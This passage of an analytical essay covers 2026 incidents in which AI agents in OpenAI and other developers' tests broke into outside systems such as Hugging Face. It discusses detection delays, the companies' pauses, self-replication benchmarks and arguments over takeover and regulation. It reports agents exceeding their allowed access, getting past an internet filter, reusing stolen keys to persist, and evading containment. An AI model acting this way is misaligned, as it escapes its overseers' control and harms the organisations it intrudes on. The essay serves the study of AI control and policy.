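| OpenAI's research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | 26 August | Agents removed from 20 July | Less than a day |
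| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government told 10 September | – | 44–74 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July | Pause announced 31 August | About 3–4 months |
| Public wikis | From May | By September | September | Clean-up of pages | About 4 months |
| Agent in an OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Run stopped, wider pause | 5 days at most |

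The delays in noticing range from under a day to about four months, and the agents moved much faster. At Hugging Face they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Someone would have had to notice within half a day to stop this, and only one of the eight cases was noticed that quickly.

OpenAI first noticed a problem when its server crashed. Agents had been writing files to the server for 76 days, and there were finally too many of them for it to handle. The crash was a "lagging indicator", a signal that appears only after the thing it measures has changed. Chin and colleagues list such indicators among the ways people lose control. With fewer agents or fewer messages, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice.

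This suggests a trade-off for any system that tries to gain lasting power. It needs to grow, and growth attracts attention. A handful of copies might stay hidden for months but could achieve little, while 10,000 would run up bills and slow down other people's machines. How much a delay costs the defenders therefore depends on how fast the intruder multiplies. If the number of copies doubles every T days, then after a delay of D days it has grown by a factor of

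2^(D/T)

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the reported act and the date on which OpenAI told the government. In that time, a system that doubled its number of copies every month would have about seven times as many, which a security team could probably deal with. One that doubled every week would have about 4,000 times as many, but after nine days it would have only about two and a half times as many. The Medicare agent did not copy itself, so the calculation only shows how much such a delay could matter.

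The latest case in the table took days to notice, while some of the earliest took months. People may be getting quicker, because OpenAI added a good deal of monitoring in between. But the table can include only incidents that people have found, so the recent ones will always seem to have been caught quickly. If an agent got in somewhere on 20 September and nobody has noticed yet, that case is missing from the table.

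The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of data and expects this to take months. Hugging Face is the most severe case OpenAI has identified so far. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most are probably minor, since an agent that reads one page it should not have may count as an incident. But nobody can say how long a typical intrusion lasts until the companies have worked through the incidents.

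Developers do not always disclose such incidents themselves. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test and changed them, but only after The Information had reported it, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Meta blamed a testing firm, Irregular, for accidentally giving the model internet access. Google and Anthropic also traced their incidents to badly configured tests. These explanations are reassuring about the models' ability to escape, because no escape was needed, but less so about the companies' ability to notice problems, because a wrongly connected test is easy to check for.

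### What the companies corrected, and when

OpenAI tried to fix the problem once before the attack on Hugging Face, but the fix failed. Its staff brought the rebuilt software server online early on 6 July, with the shared login removed and the route to administrator control blocked. According to OpenAI, agents were back on the internet 47 hours later and had a new message board 16 hours after that. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI has since admitted it could have acted sooner on the signs of trouble it already had.

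The response after 19 July was much faster and more thorough. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the server that agents were using to communicate. They stopped the hacking test the same day. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the responsible family of models was shut down, and they locked away the weights. Six days later, on 29 July, they found and shut down a last version from the same family that was still in use. It took this long even though OpenAI was searching for its own models on its own computers, with outside experts helping and its executives watching.

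Wider pauses followed. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused training for two weeks on models intended for release, though other research and product work continued. It had also put its largest planned training run on hold, and according to its *Path to Astra*, the run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. According to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), it was OpenAI's second training pause since July. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

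Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new security controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, and that experts put the computing cost of the investigation at between $4 million and $15 million. Companies accepted these costs during an expensive competition. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably treat this as evidence that institutions correct their mistakes long before a catastrophe.

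The pauses are weaker evidence about timing. All of them came after agents had entered other organisations' computers, and OpenAI's second came less than six weeks after it had announced the first. The second pause may mean that the first repairs were inadequate. It may also be a sign of progress, if better monitoring was finding things that OpenAI would previously have missed. The companies' published figures are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether the problem is shrinking.

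The pauses were also the companies' own decisions. OpenAI chose what to stop, for how long, and what would count as safe enough to restart. It will decide whether to make its emergency safeguards permanent requirements, a question raised in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A competitor that made no such changes would save the 20%.

OpenAI did face outside pressure. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, state attorneys general told the company that it may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, and asked it to preserve its records. OpenAI announced its first pause two weeks later. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the letter contributed, but a company that expects prosecutors to read its records has a reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to apply this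 kind of pressure, although here it came only after the harm.

OpenAI's new rules would shorten the delay considerably if staff follow them. Monitoring software is supposed to notify somebody within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That comes to about an hour, whereas the agents at Hugging Face needed 13 hours. OpenAI is also working on software that would stop a test when nobody answers the page. The rules depend heavily on models continuing to reveal their plans in their written reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does less reliably than its predecessor.

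### Surviving without the developer

In every case so far, the developer could end the agents' activity by stopping its own computers, though it was slow to realise that it should. That would not work if a system had moved its weights to other people's machines, so evidence on whether AI can copy itself matters more than evidence on break-ins for judging whether AI could keep power.

*RepliBench*, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, tests AI models on four parts of self-replication: getting money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The best models at the time could rent servers from cloud companies and copy lightly protected weights, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that businesses run on new customers and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI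 later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates in its self-replication evaluations had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that these were controlled tests and that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

A system with a 60% chance of success at each of four such jobs would complete all four only about 13% of the time. It would also face defenders, which most of the tests left out. But these abilities are clearly improving, and the figures predate the models that broke into Hugging Face. The systems' difficulty with identity checks lends some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on defences like a bank's identity check that exist for reasons unrelated to AI.

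The agents of 2026 got around such checks on a small scale by using other people's accounts. According to The Hacker News, they used credentials for four accounts on four services, including one to relay their traffic and another for storage. They also used free public websites where anyone can store text or files, which shows that an agent can find storage without proving who it is.

Access can also outlast the agents that gained it, even if no model is copied. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen key and the code for using it, which earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI notes that they did not need to leave anything running on the server, because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. Defenders must therefore stop the agents and also find what they left behind, as they would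 after a human intrusion.

Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* describes how the agents changed tactics whenever one route failed and kept looking for ways deeper into the company's systems until investigators contained the incident. That persistence would help an agent that was trying to stay, but the agents' tasks in July did not require them to survive. Nobody has seen how well a capable model would resist removal if it were trying to. The incidents cannot show this, because the agents in them were trying to complete their assigned tasks, but AISI-style tests can approach the question safely.

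### Whether AI power would disempower people

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks whether people would lose power if an AI system kept what it had taken. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain a great deal of power. Many other writers treat it as obvious that people would then lose power, and focus on whether AI could gain it at all.

He distinguishes three ways people might be disempowered. *Domination* means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Some power is legitimate, such as a good basketball coach's power to decide how the team trains, which the players have agreed to and benefit from. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build decent lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence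 over the decisions that shape civilisation, even if daily life remains comfortable.

An agent that kept administrator control of Hugging Face could threaten to delete its customers' work, which might amount to a limited kind of domination. People could still buy food and run their governments. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to have extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. A foothold that nobody could remove would be a serious crime and a lasting nuisance, but it would be much less severe than the outcome that people who hold the superintelligence view fear most.

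Bales's argument does not rule out such an outcome. He thinks AI systems could plausibly control people if they became very capable and numerous and people had put them in charge of crucial military and economic systems. The ability to control people might then count as domination, even if the systems never used it. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. His optimism therefore has the same weakness as Narayanan and Kapoor's, since both rely on people doing what they ought to.

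Slow adoption of AI makes it harder for an escaped system to turn a lasting foothold into power over a whole society, and it helps more with this than with preventing break-ins. If few armies and factories depend on AI, an escaped system has fewer other AI systems to recruit and has to control people by other means. This protection is partial, because it could still attack ordinary networked computers.

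Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the later steps in a similar way. Between a first failure and a permanent catastrophe, they place the spread of the harm, the failure of people's attempts to intervene, and the failure of recovery. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI can cause serious damage does not show that people could never undo it. They also describe the worry about control as a gap,

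G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is the ability of developers, governments and institutions to watch, limit and stop them. The gap widens if the first grows faster than the second. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that neither has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap may still be a safe one if people started with enough margin. The time from intrusion to discovery is at least something that people can measure, and if companies published it regularly, others could see whether this part of control was keeping up.

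### Resilience or restriction

What governments should do depends largely on whether people can recover from an intrusion. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which they take from Marchant and Stevens to mean the capacity of a system to deal with harm. This involves preparing in advance so that accidents and attacks do less damage. They prefer it to *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can have advanced AI, for example by requiring licences to build it, restricting exports of the necessary hardware or banning models that anyone can download.

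"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation would fail in practice, because the knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. Enforcing it would take increasingly harsh measures. It would also make products depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect every product built on them, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies could build the best models, only their employees would have the deep access that safety research needs.

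Opponents argue that a society might not get the chance to recover. Resilience assumes that people can still respond after the harm, and an AI system with lasting power would be working to prevent that. On this view, the time to act is before and during training, while the system is still on its developer's computers. The 2026 intrusions began at this stage. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in 2025 that regulators were right to concentrate on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it, except for rules such as transparency requirements. A regulator that followed this advice would have had little oversight of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

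The incidents give mixed support to limiting who may have advanced AI. A licensing system would almost certainly have licensed OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the best-funded developers in the world, so it would not have protected Hugging Face. But it helped to have few possible culprits. OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection within about a day by comparing stolen credentials and the name of a server. If thousands of organisations had been testing such models, many with poorer records, the investigation could have taken far longer, and an agent's owner might never have come forward.

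Safeguards during training do not have to restrict who may train. A government could let anyone train highly capable models, provided they isolate their test environments, monitor their training runs and stop them when agents cross certain limits. Narayanan and Kapoor would worry, with some reason, that such rules favour large companies. OpenAI can afford 20% more computing for parts of training and staff to answer alarms at night, while a small laboratory may not be able to. One answer is to apply the rules only above some level of capability, as long as people can measure it before the training run.

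Both camps can support several measures without settling this. Those that Narayanan and Kapoor favour whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems and mandatory reporting of failures, would shorten the delays in the table. A reporting duty could include a deadline for telling the organisations affected, which would have helped in Australia if the reported dates are right. Both camps could also support requiring developers to keep logs and an up-to-date list of where their models are running. The list would help developers find copies quickly, whereas OpenAI's search for its last copy took six days.

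The remaining disagreement is over policies such as the wide release of powerful models, which help in one future and do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but they do not specify what should prompt the change. One reasonable trigger would be an AI system that kept running on computers outside its developer's control after the developer had tried to shut it down. A government that waited for this would have strong evidence, but it would already have one such system to deal with. Acting earlier would mean relying on tests like AISI's and accepting that some restrictions might prove unnecessary.
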